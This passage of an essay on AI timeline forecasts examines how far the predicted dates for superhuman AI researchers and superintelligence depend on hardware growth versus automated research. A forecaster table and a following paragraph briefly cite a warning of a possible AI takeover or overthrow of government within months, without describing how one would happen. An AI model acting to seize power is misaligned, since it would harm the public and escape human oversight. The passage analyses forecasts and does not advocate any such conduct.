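| 2035 | 2039 | 2052 |
| 2045 | 2058 | 2097 |

When the forecast date is distant, the hardware assumption can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Whether algorithms depend on compute also changes the date in the bottom row by almost forty years.

Changes in hardware growth can have little effect on forecasts for 2027. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the hardware for 2027 is already running or under construction, though a sudden cut in chip supplies could still affect these forecasts. If the rate of progress halved tomorrow, a milestone one year away would be two years away.

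A forecast of a near date can seem insensitive to hardware growth but become sensitive to it if the forecast is too optimistic. Suppose a milestone needs a hundred times more effective compute than the forecaster thought. At the recent pace of growth, the error adds less than two years, but it adds perhaps eight if the extra compute has to come after hardware growth and algorithmic progress have both slowed.

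### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That evidence concerns how fast AI research is going, not when computers will match a brain.

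The forecasts are easy to misread because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Role of hardware growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | An input to the model, but not the reason for the new date |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Small if automated research succeeds quickly |
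| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months | Small; the argument is about research ability |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | Small; automated research supplies most of the progress |
| Paul Christiano | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government | A "reasonable chance" of a world where it happens within six months | Small; the time is too short for much new hardware |
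| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Small, since the explosion would happen on roughly fixed compute |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Probably large, if there is no such explosion |

Christiano is on OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity. His warning doesn't give a date for superintelligence, and he put no number on it in the passage that Mother Jones quotes. Mowshowitz summarizes his position as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. A takeover might not require AI that beats experts at everything, so his warning could come true before the AI Futures Project's second milestone.

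Until a few months before he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. To support his comparison of AI research with mathematics, he argues that developers care whether a new method works, not whether it leads to a beautiful theory, and that progress often comes from very persistently combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier.

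If so, a lack of compute didn't delay the discovery, and a large number of tireless AI researchers might find many similar ideas. But because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, it would have been less useful on the smaller computers of 2015, and small experiments might have understated its value. Patel's example is therefore better evidence that discovery could be faster than that progress doesn't depend on hardware.

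In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel published on 27 November 2026, Google DeepMind researcher Erdil said he disagreed with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is. Such a singularity might bring ten years of progress in six months without much more compute or outside data. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

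The two men disagree mainly about the returns to research when hardware stays fixed, not about how quickly factories will make chips. Some of the remaining gap between their headline dates, 2027 and 2040, comes from the use of different milestones and of medians. Their views are closer than those dates suggest. When they considered the same event by the same date, one gave it a probability of about 20 per cent and the other somewhat more than 50.

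An example shows how medians exaggerate such a difference, and why hardware affects Erdil's date more. Suppose full automation immediately follows an intelligence explosion, and slower chip growth delays every other route to automation by seven years. A forecaster with Erdil's numbers still gives automation a 20 per cent chance before 2029, but their median moves from 2040 to 2047. A forecaster who gives the explosion a 55 per cent chance before 2029 has a median before 2029, which the delay doesn't change, although it pushes back much of the remaining 45 per cent.

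### How much compute the near dates still assume

A forecast for 2027 that depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research is weakest in its evidence for that speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more hardware may explain some of the apparent speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely expanded experimental compute faster than usual, because experiments become more valuable when researchers get more done.

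Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Tadepalli estimates that if experimental compute grew at twice its trend rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no more help from AI. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' equation that includes human researchers gives about 1.2 times. Either speedup is well short of the doubling METR found, but it would mean AI accounted for less of the acceleration. The faster compute growth would also be hard to sustain, since a company can't shift compute from other uses to experiments indefinitely.

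Another way to compare AI's help with hardware is to ask how much compute researchers would give up for it. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made Anthropic's staff about seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 91 per cent of its experimental compute than give up its best models. But when OpenAI asked its researchers, the median respondent was willing to give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to use current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast.

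At threefold annual growth, compute recovers from a 30 per cent cut in about four months and from a 91 per cent cut in over two years. AI's help is therefore worth a few months of hardware growth by the survey answer, but years by the sevenfold figure. The survey has its own problems, since it covers a different company, uses an already useful model as its baseline, and relies on people imagining the loss of a third of their computers, which they find hard. Still, it measures a trade-off rather than a flattering multiple, and its answer gives much less support to the prospect of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

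Tadepalli also objects that METR measured progress in AI research, which is little evidence of whether automated researchers could quickly produce a system that beats experts in every field. They might need data from laboratories, factories or human judgment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030 but acknowledges that today's models lack basic learning abilities that make people productive. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove such limitations fairly quickly.

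If they can't, hardware growth could again determine much of the wait. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, but superintelligence still needs a hundred times as much physical compute, even with the better algorithms the researcher finds. At fivefold annual growth, that compute would be available in late 2030. At 1.43-fold growth, it would take until about 2040.
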